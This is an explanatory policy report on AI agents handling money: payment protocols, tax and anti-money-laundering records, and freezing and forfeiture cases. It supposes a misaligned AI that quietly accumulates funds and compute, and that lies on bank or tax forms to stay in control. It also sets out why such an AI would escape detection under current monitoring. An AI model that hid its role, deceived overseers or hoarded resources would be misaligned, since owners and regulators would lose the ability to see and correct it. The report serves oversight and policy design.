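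Few people seem to have wanted to shop through ChatGPT. It had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but a month later news broke that OpenAI was closing Instant Checkout because of "lackluster performance", according to Forrester's *Agentic Payments In B2C Commerce*. OpenAI itself said the first version wasn't flexible enough, as quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. Most merchants with an app inside ChatGPT now appear to send buyers to their own websites to pay.

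Companies have kept building these systems anyway. In June, Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership to help merchants accept Visa payments that agents start (PYMNTS, *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce*, 2026). In China, Alipay has launched its own protocol for agent payments and supports shopping in Alibaba's Qwen app. By September, browser agents could complete a Shopify checkout, but only after the buyer confirmed the order (Southern, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, 2026).

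### Approvals and budgets

Stripe also offers a wallet for agents through Link, its service for saving payment details. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that the agent requests money for a purchase and its user approves the request on a website or phone. The agent then receives a single-use card number and never sees the user's real card. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* states that the service is available only to customers in the United States and Canada, though the sellers can be anywhere.

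At launch, a person had to review every request, but Stripe planned to let agents act alone within limits that people set. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* now advertises a choice between approving each purchase and approving a budget.

Any busy company will choose a budget over approving each purchase. If the newsletter's AI made 50 purchases a day, its owner would receive 18,250 approval requests a year, and she would soon approve them without reading them. A budget protects her better because it still limits spending when she stops paying attention. Running Unattended describes an agent, Tally, whose kill switch was a file named STOP. The switch worked only because Tally obeyed it. The agent's $100 prepaid card and the narrow permissions on its accounts would have limited it even if it hadn't obeyed.

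A spending limit also restricts AI-controlled wealth more directly than an identity check does. If the newsletter has $2 million in the bank but its AI can spend only $5,000 a month, the AI controls $60,000 a year and the owner controls the rest. However, success gives the owner a reason to relax the limit. A growing business may need a larger advertising budget, and an owner who trusts her AI may prefer to remove the limit altogether.

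Stripe sells a related product, Issuing for agents, to businesses. Hill says its features include cards, stored funds and rules for when agents may move money, and suggests that online marketplaces could issue cards to their sellers so that the sellers' agents can pay suppliers. This is close to a bank account for an AI. As with other products sold under that description, the customer is a company or a person, and the agent has permission to use the account. If a provider offered an account in the agent's own name, a US court would still have to decide whose money was in it, because the agent couldn't own it.

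### How card networks recognise agents

Visa and Mastercard have gone further than Stripe and OpenAI in making agents recognisable. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reports that when a customer authorises an agent, Visa or Mastercard can supply a token limited to what the customer wants. The agent can use it with many sellers, and the network verifies each payment. According to the FIDO Alliance, Mastercard also worked with Google to develop Verifiable Intent, a framework compatible with AP2 that lets users authorise and control what agents do for them. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the FIDO group that is turning this work into a standard.

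AP2 relies on other systems to identify the agent. According to *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* by Eco, a company that sells payment software, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does this by having the agent sign its requests to a shop's website, so the shop can tell a recognised shopping agent from an unknown bot.

Visa built its protocol on Web Bot Auth, a method from Cloudflare, which protects a large share of websites from attacks and unwanted bots. An agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key, the agent signs each request with the matching secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. A valid signature proves that the request came from, say, OpenAI's agent, but it doesn't show which user sent the agent or whether anyone is watching it.

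These schemes could make AI spending much easier to see. PayPal notes that AP2 can show the card issuer whether an agent made the purchase and whether a human was present. An ordinary card payment doesn't include this information. If a bank saw that agents had made every purchase on a company's card for a year with no human present, it would have good reason to ask who was supervising them.

But the label appears only if the agent uses a system that provides it, and the newsletter's AI can keep paying with an ordinary debit card. Shops could give better treatment to agents that identify themselves, for example by letting them past the bot checks that stopped several agents in the field trials. An honest AI-operated business would then have a reason to use the labelled systems, even if no law required it to.

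### Paying in stablecoins with x402

Cards work poorly for very small payments. Xu points out that a processor's minimum fee may be 30 cents, which is 300 times the tenth of a cent an agent might want to pay to use another company's AI model once.

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402 for such payments. The name comes from 402, a web status code meaning "Payment Required" that the web's designers reserved decades ago and hardly anyone used. When an agent requests data from a website, the site responds with the code, a price and a wallet address. The agent signs a payment in stablecoins and repeats its request. The site, or a firm that works for it, verifies the signature and records the payment on a blockchain, and the agent gets its data without anyone having to open an account with the seller.

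In September 2025, Cloudflare and Coinbase announced a foundation to promote x402. Cloudflare also developed a system that lets websites charge AI companies for collecting their pages. It can therefore help a website recognise an agent and charge it, but neither step requires the site to know who owns the agent.

An x402 signature proves only that whoever holds the wallet's key approved the payment. If a user's exchange account holds the money, the exchange has already identified her. If an agent holds the key to its own wallet, there may be no human approval at all. Eco describes an AP2 extension, which Google developed with Coinbase and others, that settles stablecoin payments through x402, so a user's signed mandate can accompany the payment.

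| Payment rail | Who must be identified | Who checks, and when | What a payment proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business bank account | The company, its main owners and a manager | The bank, when the account opens | Someone with access to the account sent the money |
| Card sales through a processor | The selling company and the people behind it | The processor, at sign-up | The buyer's bank approved the charge |
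| AP2 with a card | The cardholder | Her bank, when her account opens | She approved the purchase or the limits on it |
| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | The cardholder and the seller | Her bank and the seller's processor, before the sale | She gave a one-time permission for this seller and amount |
| Visa's and Mastercard's agent tokens | The cardholder | Her bank, when her account opens | The purchase falls within what she authorised |
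| x402 from a self-held wallet | Nobody | An exchange, if the money moves into a bank account | Whoever holds the key approved the payment |

An agent faces identity checks again when it converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. An exchange that pays dollars into a bank account has to identify its customer, and when it sends a larger transfer to another exchange, FATF's "travel rule" requires it to pass on details of the sender and recipient. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that if agents had their own currency, people could supervise the points where it was exchanged for ordinary money. Stablecoins already have such points, and their issuers can often freeze the coins.

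How much this helps depends on what an agent can buy with cryptocurrency. Xu imagines agents that spend the cryptocurrency they earn on computing power and energy, and so never need a human to handle their finances. Conway's agents already pay for their servers in stablecoins. But a lawful business also has to pay tax, and probably rent and wages, which usually requires bank money. An agent that sold only data and bought only computing could put off converting its cryptocurrency into bank money for a long time, although its suppliers would still know what they had sold and to which wallet.

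### "Know your agent"

The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* states that service providers "cannot reliably validate agent identity" and that trust frameworks for agents do not yet exist. Proposals to fill this gap are often called "know your agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. In 2025, for instance, the identity-checking firm Trulioo proposed that agents carry a digital passport. The issuer would verify the agent's developer, record a fixed version of its code and link the agent to a user's permission.

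Requiring an agent's code to stay the same would catch some of the agents that worry pessimists most. If an Automaton rewrote itself, it would no longer match its passport, so a shop could refuse to deal with it. The requirement would be less useful for the newsletter. Its AI might do something quite different next month because the owner changed its instructions or the developer updated the underlying model, even though the newsletter's own code stayed the same.

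Xu favours letting AI agents create their own cryptographic identities without anyone's approval. An agent would build a reputation from the jobs it completed, which other agents could check on a blockchain. It could even borrow money against that reputation, since defaulting would damage it. A good reputation might be a reliable sign that an agent will deliver a translation on time, but it would be weak evidence that the agent is aligned, because a misaligned AI that wants to grow rich also has a strong incentive to be a reliable supplier.

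A passport could trace an agent to a person and distinguish it from other agents, as Arbel and colleagues want, but it would not show whether that person is paying attention. One remedy would be to require owners to renew their agents' permissions every three months. An AI whose owner had died or disappeared would lose access to its accounts within that time. The measure would detect inattentive owners much less reliably, because they could renew without looking at anything.

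Financial regulation already contains a rule that could extend to AI agents. FATF's standard requires banks to identify their customers and any person who acts on a customer's behalf. If the newsletter's owner hired a bookkeeper and gave him authority over the bank account, the bank would have to check who he was and whether she had authorised him. If she gave an AI the same authority, the rule as written wouldn't apply, because the AI isn't a person. Regulators could require banks to record when software has authority over an account, and who is responsible for the software, without giving it any legal status. Banks would mostly have to rely on customers to tell them, but an honest owner would have little reason to refuse.

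## What tax records and financial monitoring can detect

Even if banks never ask about software, an AI-operated business leaves records with payment firms, state governments and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority. Suppose 5,000 people subscribe to the newsletter and each pays $10 a month by card, so it takes in $600,000 a year. It belongs to a US limited liability company with one owner. An AI agent chooses the stories, sets the price and spends the money, and the owner only signs what the law requires her to sign. The company pays all its taxes. In 2026 it would create these records:

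| Record | Who makes it, and for whom | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Company registration | The owner, for the state | The company's name, its address and an agent who accepts legal papers |
| Application for a tax number | The owner, for the IRS | The name of a human "responsible party" |
| Identity checks | The bank and the card processor, for their own files | The owner and the manager, who are the same person |
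| Transaction records | The bank and the card processor, for their own files | Every payment in and out |
| Form 1099-K | The card processor, for the IRS | $600,000 in card payments |
| Form 1099-NEC | The company, for the IRS | Each freelancer it paid $2,000 or more |
| Sales tax returns | The company, for any state where it owes the tax | Sales in that state |
| Income tax return | The owner, for the IRS | Income, expenses by category and profit |

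The card income is the easiest part to see. Card processors must report all card payments to a business, however small (IRS, 2025). The processor sends the company a copy of Form 1099-K by the end of January, and the IRS gets its own by the end of March if the processor files electronically. The form shows the gross amount, so the IRS would see $600,000 even if the processor kept $35,000 of it in fees, which the owner would deduct on her tax return. If she declared only $400,000, the difference would stand out. Block Advisors' *Form 1099-K*, a guide from a tax service for small businesses, notes that the IRS contacts companies when it thinks the figures disagree, though it may not match the form to individual lines of the return.

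Sales tax depends on what a company sells and where its customers live. Some states don't tax newsletters. Most states require an out-of-state seller to collect the tax only once its sales there pass a minimum, often $100,000 a year. California, the most populous state, has about 12% of the US population, so if subscribers were spread in proportion to population, it would account for only about $70,000 of the newsletter's yearly sales. The newsletter might file sales tax returns only in its home state.

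The income tax return is the record most likely to make an absent owner look at the business again. The profit of a one-owner company normally goes on the owner's personal return, on Schedule C. If the newsletter had expenses of $325,000, its owner would have to declare a profit of $275,000 and pay about $75,000 in federal tax, even if the AI left all the money in the company's account. Few people would sign such a return without asking questions. If the company had chosen to be taxed as a corporation, it would pay the tax itself and she would get no such bill.

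None of these records shows that an AI makes the decisions. The closest they come is a question on Schedule C about whether the owner "materially participated" in running the business, which is used to limit the losses that passive investors can deduct. An absent owner should answer no, but an owner who had hired a human manager could give the same answer.

### Income is easier to see than spending

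Suppose $150,000 of the newsletter's expenses went on servers and AI models. Form 1099-K reports the payments a business receives, not its purchases. The hosting company's form would show its total card sales without listing its customers, and the newsletter generally doesn't have to file a form about payments to a corporation. The IRS would get only an entry on the owner's return, such as "cloud services, $150,000", and many human-run software companies have a similar entry.

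This gap is serious because AI-controlled wealth is worrying mainly for what it can buy. Banks and hosting companies have detailed records of the spending, but the authorities usually need a reason to ask for them.

Payments to freelancers leave a better record, though businesses have had to report fewer of them since the start of 2026. Before then, a business had to report any freelancer it paid $600 or more in a year. According to the law firm Groom (2025), a tax law passed in July 2025 raised that threshold to $2,000 and will adjust it for inflation. If the AI paid a proofreader $12,000 in a year, the IRS would still receive a form naming the proofreader. It would no longer receive one for an illustrator paid $1,500, although that income would still be taxable.

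The same law restored an older and much higher limit for payment apps and online marketplaces. They must report a seller to the IRS only if the seller takes in more than $20,000 and makes more than 200 sales in a year. So an AI-run shop that sold $15,000 worth of posters through a marketplace might generate no federal form except its owner's tax return. The limits make no difference for a business the size of the newsletter.

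### Cash, transfers and suspicion

Other US reports, which FinCEN also collects, depend on how the money moves. FinCEN's review of fiscal year 2025 lists the main ones. A bank reports cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and a shop reports a cash payment of more than $10,000 from a customer. The newsletter takes no cash, so its $600,000 would not trigger either report.

Banks also have to keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more and pass on details of the sender and recipient. Regulators proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers but withdrew the plan in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

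The rule on foreign accounts, unlike the others, separates control from ownership. An American must report foreign accounts worth more than $10,000 in total if she has a financial interest in them or signature authority over them. A company treasurer who can move money in the firm's foreign accounts may have to file a report even though she owns none of it. An AI with the same power doesn't file, because it isn't a person. Still, the rule is a precedent for recording who can spend money separately from who owns it.

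Of these reports, only the suspicious activity report calls for judgement. For banks, the minimum is $5,000, and the bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that one of the legal grounds applies.

The European Union collects similar information, with different limits. Since 2023, online platforms have had to report their sellers' income to tax authorities, except for people who make fewer than 30 sales of goods a year, worth no more than €2,000 in total. Since 2024, payment firms have had to report any business that receives more than 25 cross-border payments in a quarter. A newsletter with subscribers in several EU countries would exceed that limit within days. Banks must report suspicious transactions of any amount.

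A new EU anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, replaces many national rules with a single set and bans cash payments above €10,000 in business. It also requires companies to identify their beneficial owners, including people who control a company by means other than shares. An AI that ran a company would largely fit that description, but only a human can be a beneficial owner. A European version of the newsletter would therefore be more visible than the American one, though the same absent woman would still be named in its records.

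### The ownership database

For a short time, the American newsletter would also have had to report its owner to FinCEN under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. According to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026), the reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. Courts blocked it several times, and on 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the rule against American companies. An interim rule later that month exempted them, leaving only about 20,000 foreign companies covered, less than 0.1% of the original number.

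American companies' exemption from reporting their beneficial owners became permanent in August 2026. FinCEN will also delete what Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), which presents the change as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the law and that the deletion would destroy evidence of unsolved crimes (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026)). The companies remain exempt for now but might have to report again if the states win. It is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting the data, according to the law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial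 Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026).

For a single AI-operated business, little has been lost. The report would have named the newsletter's owner, whom the bank and the IRS already know, and it had no question about AI. It would have been more useful for finding connections between companies. If one person owned 300 small firms, all run by copies of the same agent, a database search could have shown that in seconds. Without the database, the connection is harder to find because state registries often don't record owners, each bank sees only its own customers, and confidentiality rules limit what the IRS can share with other agencies. Shell companies and nominees have always made ownership data less reliable, but an honest absent owner would have reported her real name.

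Banks still have to identify a company's owners when it opens an account. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed that banks should no longer have to repeat the check every time an existing customer opens another account. *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026) reports that companies open about 5.46 million accounts a year. Most of the repeat checks probably produce nothing new, but if a business's owner has been away for two years, opening a second account is one of the few times someone at the bank might ask to speak to her.

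### How much of the data investigators use

FinCEN received more than 28.7 million reports in fiscal year 2025, or about 78,000 a day. These included 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the great majority of the reports concern people who merely used a lot of cash.

Nobody knows what share of suspicious activity reports proves useful. According to MeriTalk, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that investigators usually don't track which ones help. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in 2025, but a search for one name covers millions of reports, so the count is a poor measure of how many reports anyone read.

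GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. One reason is that the $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972. If it had kept pace with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports.

The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of how the reports are useful. In 88.6% of the criminal investigations that the IRS opened in 2025, the main suspect appeared in at least one report, but only 11.7% of the investigations began with a report. The published figures imply roughly 2,600 new investigations, so about 300 began this way. Investigators evidently find the reports very helpful once they have a suspect, but use them much less often to find one.

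This makes lawful AI-controlled wealth harder to detect. With no victim to complain, an investigation would have to start from the financial data alone, which is the least common way for one to start.

### Why an honest business doesn't stand out

Banks look for patterns drawn from known crimes, and FinCEN publishes studies to help them recognise these patterns. For example, the law firm Orrick (2026) summarises a FinCEN study of reports about suspected human smuggling. The warning signs included senders and recipients with no verifiable relationship, transfers along known migration routes, and unusual amounts of cash near the Mexican border. The newsletter receives thousands of small, regular card payments and spends the money on servers, advertising and proofreading, which is normal for an honest online business.

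Banks must also report activity that is out of character for a customer. They judge what is normal partly from the customer's own past, so they may not notice an AI even if it spends money in ways no person would. If an AI has run the newsletter from its first day, the bank considers the AI's habits normal. If it took over gradually from a human manager, each month might look much like the one before.

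Penalties push banks in the same direction. FinCEN issued more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in 2025, including one against TD Bank. Regulators can punish a bank that overlooks money laundering, but no rule requires it to notice that software sets a customer's prices. An employee who looked into that would have less time for cases that could get the bank fined.

If the bank filed a report anyway and wrote that a program seemed to be running the company, an investigator might look for fraud or unpaid tax, find neither, and close the case. The report would then count as a false alarm, even if the AI were misaligned and had been saving money for years.

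Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, law enforcement can have FinCEN ask thousands of financial institutions whether they hold accounts for a named person. In 2025 FinCEN sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations and received 64,259 positive answers, an average of more than nine per name. Such a request could reveal an AI's scattered accounts quite quickly if they were in one owner's name. But the law allows requests only when there is credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering, so they can't be used to look for lawful wealth.

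### What a tax audit could find

Tax offices can examine a business without suspecting a crime, and reports from third parties help them a great deal. The IRS has estimated that people misreport about 1% of income such as wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. The estimate rises to about 6% when third parties report most of the income but withhold nothing, 15% when they report some of it, and 55% when they report little or none.

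The IRS knows the newsletter's card income almost exactly, but hardly anyone else reports its expenses, so a dishonest business could exaggerate them. Small businesses like this one belong to the 55% group in the IRS's estimates. An AI that wanted to stay within the law could easily do so by keeping every receipt.

In recent years the IRS has audited about 4 in every 1,000 individual tax returns. At that rate, a business has a 96% chance of going ten years without an audit, though the rate varies with income and type of business. An auditor who examined the newsletter would ask whether the $150,000 for servers was a real business expense. If the AI provided the invoices, the auditor would have no reason to ask who had decided to rent the servers.

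The auditor might learn more by meeting the owner. If she couldn't explain what the servers were for, or how the price had risen from $8 to $10, it would soon be obvious that she didn't run the business. But she can send an accountant instead, and it isn't an offence to own a business without running it. The auditor would probably note that the tax was correct and close the case.

The optimists are right that a business of this kind can hardly hide its income, since the IRS would know about the $600,000 by the end of March whether or not the owner declared it. But the pessimists are also right that the system, working normally, would not lead anyone from that figure to the AI. Deezer can recognise AI-made music because the models leave traces in the sound, but a well-prepared tax return looks the same whether a person or an AI prepared it.

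### Registering agents

The most direct remedy is the register Hadfield and Koh describe, which would list agents and the principals accountable for them. *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (Hadfield, 2024) had already proposed that anyone dealing with an agent must verify its registration, and that the agent must disclose in every transaction who is legally responsible for it.

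The duty to verify is the strongest part of the proposal because it doesn't depend only on the agent's honesty. If hosting companies had to check the registration of any agent that rented servers, the authorities could track spending that tax forms don't record. A host that ignored the rule would risk its business, and there are far fewer large hosts than agents.

However, a hosting company can't always tell that it is dealing with an agent. The newsletter's AI pays with the company's debit card and could give the owner's name. The host could check every customer, but it would mostly learn their identities, which banks already check.

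Deciding what to register is also hard. A program can run as a thousand copies in the morning and ten in the afternoon, and Hadfield acknowledges that an agent could disappear and reappear in another form. She thinks the law can deal with this by drawing artificial boundaries, as it does when it requires a company to have a unique name and to dissolve formally. One workable approach would be to register the business rather than each copy. The newsletter would register once, as a company whose spending an AI decides, however many copies of the AI it used.

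A register could also record how an agent had behaved. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should be blacklisted for good. Long records help honest traders avoid cheats, but they can also send all the customers to a few agents with long, favourable histories. The records are of little use if agents can falsify them. Hadfield and Koh also suggest licences for agents in fields such as law and finance, or a requirement that they trade only on approved platforms. Regulators could then see clearly what those agents were doing, but the rules would also keep out many harmless agents.

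### A question on a form

A cheaper approach would be to add a question to a form that companies already fill in. Argentina's draft law is similar in that it would put the word "Automatizada" in the names of companies that operate without human workers. In the United States, the question could go on the income tax return, the state's annual company filing or the bank's account-opening form.

A form that asked whether a company "uses AI" would be useless, because an owner who asks a chatbot to check her spelling would have to say yes. It would be better to ask whether software can spend more than, say, $10,000 a month without a person approving each payment, and who last reviewed the spending. This would treat software somewhat like a treasurer with signature authority over a foreign account. The spending question would also catch ordinary programs that reorder stock or buy advertising automatically,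 so the form would also need to ask whether a person set the rules the program follows.

Asking new business customers who makes their decisions would take banks little time. At one minute for each of the 5.46 million business accounts opened in a year, it would take about 91,000 hours across the whole banking system. Checking the answers would cost far more. RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020) cites a GAO study of eleven institutions, where verifying customers' identity accounted for 29% of the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules, and reporting suspicious and other activity for another 28%. To find out who really made the decisions, a bank would also have to examine how the customer's software worked, and few banks have staff who could do that.

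False alarms would be a bigger problem than paperwork. Suppose a million companies declared that an AI controlled their spending, and in 100 of them the AI was pursuing aims the owner did not intend. Suppose also, optimistically, that a reviewer would recognise 90% of the bad cases and wrongly suspect only 1% of the others. The review would find 90 bad cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be justified.

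Regulators could limit their checks to companies above a certain size, or to those where nobody had reviewed the spending for a year. A threshold of $10 million in annual revenue would make the task manageable and cover any single AI-operated business that had become very rich. But it would miss ten thousand firms that each made $100,000, unless the answers went into a database showing which firms shared an owner or agent. The United States is dismantling the database that came closest to this.

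### Who would answer truthfully

An attentive owner has little reason to lie to her bank about whether an AI runs her business, unless telling the truth would hurt her. If banks treated a yes as a warning sign and closed accounts, owners would learn to say no. Banks might well do that, since turning away a small customer is cheaper than investigating one. Lawmakers would therefore have to make clear that an AI-operated business is an acceptable customer and that a yes is not in itself grounds for suspicion.

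If the owner is absent, the AI would probably fill in the form and she would sign it. An AI like Fable, which refused to enter a false date of birth in Andon Labs' trial, would probably answer truthfully, but one like Neon might give whatever answer allowed it to continue. A misaligned AI that was saving for its own purposes would have the strongest reason to say that a person was in charge.

It would be worth asking on tax returns and bank forms whether an AI runs the business, because a false answer can be an offence. If a misaligned AI had to declare its role and lied, an otherwise lawful business would become unlawful. A freelancer who had only ever dealt with software, or a hosting company that saw a program log in every night, would then have a possible offence to report.

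## Freezing, forfeiture and dissolution: what enforcement cases show

If an AI lies on a bank form, prosecutors have an offence to pursue. But suppose the newsletter's AI has never lied. It has saved $2 million and begun to rent far more computing power than a newsletter needs, and someone at the hosting company has noticed. The owner could stop it by changing a few passwords, but if she refuses or nobody can find her, anyone else who wants to stop it needs legal grounds.

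### The remedies

US law has eight main ways to immobilise or take a business's money, or to end the business. Most other countries have something similar.

| Remedy | Who orders it | Usual ground | Speed | What happens to the assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court freezing order | A judge | A strong case and a risk that the money will disappear | A day or two in an emergency | The owner keeps them but can't move them |
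| Sanctions | The Treasury | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Immediate | The owner keeps them but can't move them, often for years |
| Criminal forfeiture | A judge, after a conviction | A link to the offence | Months or years | The state keeps them |
| Civil forfeiture | A judge, or sometimes the seizing agency if nobody objects | A link to an offence, with or without a conviction | Days to seize, months or years to keep | The state keeps them |
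| Tax levy | The IRS | Unpaid tax | Usually at least 51 days after the final notice, for a bank account | The IRS takes what the owner owes and leaves the rest |
| Receivership | A judge | Fraud, insolvency, waste or deadlock | Days to months | A receiver manages them for the owners and creditors |
| Administrative dissolution | The state's company registry | Missed fees or annual reports | About two months after a warning | Creditors come first, then owners |
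| Court-ordered dissolution | A judge | Unlawful business or hopeless deadlock | Months or years | Creditors come first, then owners |

Criminal forfeiture is part of a sentence, so it requires a defendant whom a court can convict, which can be a company but not an AI. In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself, as in *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency*. The government must show that the property is more likely than not linked to an offence. If nobody files a sworn claim by the deadline, the government usually wins by default. An AI can't swear a claim, so an absent owner who missed the notice could lose money that she would have won back in court.

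Receivership suits an AI-operated business best, because a receiver takes over the management without changing the ownership. The receiver could cut off the AI's access on the first day and then work out what it had been doing. But a regulator with a case or someone with a stake in the business, such as a shareholder or an unpaid creditor, has to request a receiver, and there will be no unpaid creditors to do so if the AI pays its bills on time.

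### Honest income as a defence

Forfeiture always requires an offence. If 5,000 people paid $10 a month for a newsletter and received it, there is no offence to link the money to. It isn't a crime for software to have aims that its owner didn't intend. Britain's unexplained wealth orders make people explain where their property came from, but a court can grant one only if their known lawful income looks too small to pay for what they have, or if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the property came from unlawful conduct. The newsletter's tax returns would rule out the first ground, and its subscription records would make the second hard to argue.

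US authorities have nevertheless seized legally earned money. It is a crime to split up a large cash deposit to keep the bank from reporting it, even if the cash is clean. In 2013 the IRS seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa and had kept her deposits small. It dropped the case more than a year later. The Treasury's inspector general for tax reviewed a sample of such cases in 2017 and found that, where the source of the money was known, it was legal in about nine out of ten cases. In 2019 Congress restricted these seizures to money that came from crime or that the owner had split up to hide another crime.

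So the link to an offence can be quite thin. The newsletter takes no cash, but an AI that broke a reporting rule without understanding it could put honest income at risk. The restaurant case also shows that when the authorities use this power too aggressively, owners fight back, newspapers take their side, and legislators narrow the power.

### Grounds that remain

Unpaid tax is the most practical ground, because the IRS doesn't need a judge to take money from a bank account. It sends a bill and later a final notice, which gives the owner 30 days to request a hearing. It then orders the bank to hold the money, and the bank hands it over 21 days later. If the money seems about to disappear, the IRS can skip most of the waiting. But it can take only what the owner owes. If she fraudulently avoided all $75,000 of federal tax on a year's profit, she would owe $131,250 plus interest, including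 the 75% fraud penalty, and the AI would still have nearly $1.9 million to spend.

Operating without a required licence can lead to much larger losses. An AI selling newsletters or translations would hardly need one, but an AI that began to hold or forward other people's money would have to register with FinCEN and get licences in most states. Running such a business without them is a federal crime, and the government can seek forfeiture of all the money involved, even if every customer was satisfied. An AI couldn't run a payment service for long without a licence, and it would have to disclose who is in charge when applying for one.

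A false statement made to open a bank account does not easily justify forfeiting the money in it. Suppose the AI invented a human manager for the bank's form. Whoever is responsible has probably committed an offence, and the bank would close the account. But the $2 million came from subscribers, so to forfeit it, a prosecutor would have to persuade a judge that it came from the lie. The risk is greater if the AI has used honest income to disguise money from fraud, because forfeiture for money laundering can extend to the honest income as well.

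If the business has no owner at all, the state can sometimes step in. Banks must hand over abandoned accounts to the state, usually after three to five years, but the newsletter's account is used every day, so it doesn't look abandoned. A check is more likely when an owner dies, because the business passes to her heirs and the executor has to list what she owned. Somebody will probably look at the accounts within months.

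A registry could dissolve a memberless company of the kind Bayern proposed if it missed an annual report, but an AI can file a report and pay the fee as easily as it pays for servers. If the company were dissolved, it would have no members to receive what was left after its debts, so the remainder would probably go to the state. In Britain it would go to the Crown.

A bank doesn't need any of these grounds to close an account. Its contract normally lets it do so for almost any reason, often without giving one. Payment processors can do the same, and may hold back some of the money for months in case customers want refunds. This stops a business faster than most court cases could, but it doesn't take away the owner's money. The bank typically sends her a cheque for the balance, so even an absent owner learns that something is wrong. If she signs the forms for a new account without asking what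 happened, the AI can resume trading within a week or two.

### Suing an organisation with nobody in charge

The case against Ooki DAO is the closest US regulators have come to suing a business with no ordinary management. From 2019 to 2021 the company bZeroX ran trading software on the Ethereum blockchain, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*. Its founders then handed control to a DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, sued the DAO for offering trades with borrowed money without registering and for failing to check its customers' identities. The CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

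Nobody came to court to defend the Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explained that anyone who did would have shown that they were a member, and might have become personally liable. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* notes that after the *Sarcuni* ruling, anyone holding a DAO's voting tokens might be jointly liable, so a victim could demand the whole sum from any one of them.

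On 8 June 2023, less than nine months after the CFTC sued, the court entered a default judgment against the DAO and ordered it to pay $643,542. The court also held that the DAO was a "person" under the law on futures trading and so could break that law, which the CFTC (2023) called a precedent. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) permanently bans the DAO from trading and orders it to take down its website. If the DAO doesn't obey, US companies that host the website or register its name must remove the offending pages once they learn of the order. They must also keep the records and tell the CFTC about any other website the DAO controls.

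For an AI with no owner, the order to hosting companies would probably do the most damage. A newsletter without a website or domain name soon stops gaining subscribers, however much money is in its wallet. The penalty would be harder to collect. The judgment against Ooki DAO doesn't identify an account or wallet to take the money from, and programs on a blockchain keep running when a website disappears. The CFTC had more success pursuing people. In 2022 bZeroX and its two founders agreed to pay $250,000, and the CFTC's order also made the founders liable for debts arising from the DAO's violations.

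The Ooki DAO case is a fairly weak precedent because nobody argued the other side. It also depended on an offence, since Ooki DAO was in a business that requires registration with the CFTC and hadn't registered. The CFTC's head of enforcement accused its founders of setting it up to evade the law. An ownerless AI that sold translations wouldn't have to register with the CFTC.

### Sanctions and software that nobody can change

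Sanctions get around this difficulty only in some cases. The Treasury can block property without convicting anyone, but under the main US sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the emergency must involve a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property. An American woman's newsletter meets neither condition. An AI with no owner has no nationality, so it is hard to see whose foreign interest the Treasury could point to.

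The law also fit poorly when the Treasury tried to sanction a piece of software. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits, say, 100 ether into a pool and gets a password, then uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a new wallet. With thousands of users, outsiders can hardly tell which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 over nearly $7 billion in alleged money laundering. North Korean hackers were among its users.

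Six other users sued, including one who had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. They lost in the trial court but won on appeal in November 2024. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, wrote for the appeals court that property means something a person can own, and nobody could own Tornado Cash's core programs. Its developers had given up control of them in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and since then no one had been able to change them, delete them or keep anyone from using them. The programs kept running despite the sanctions, and the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

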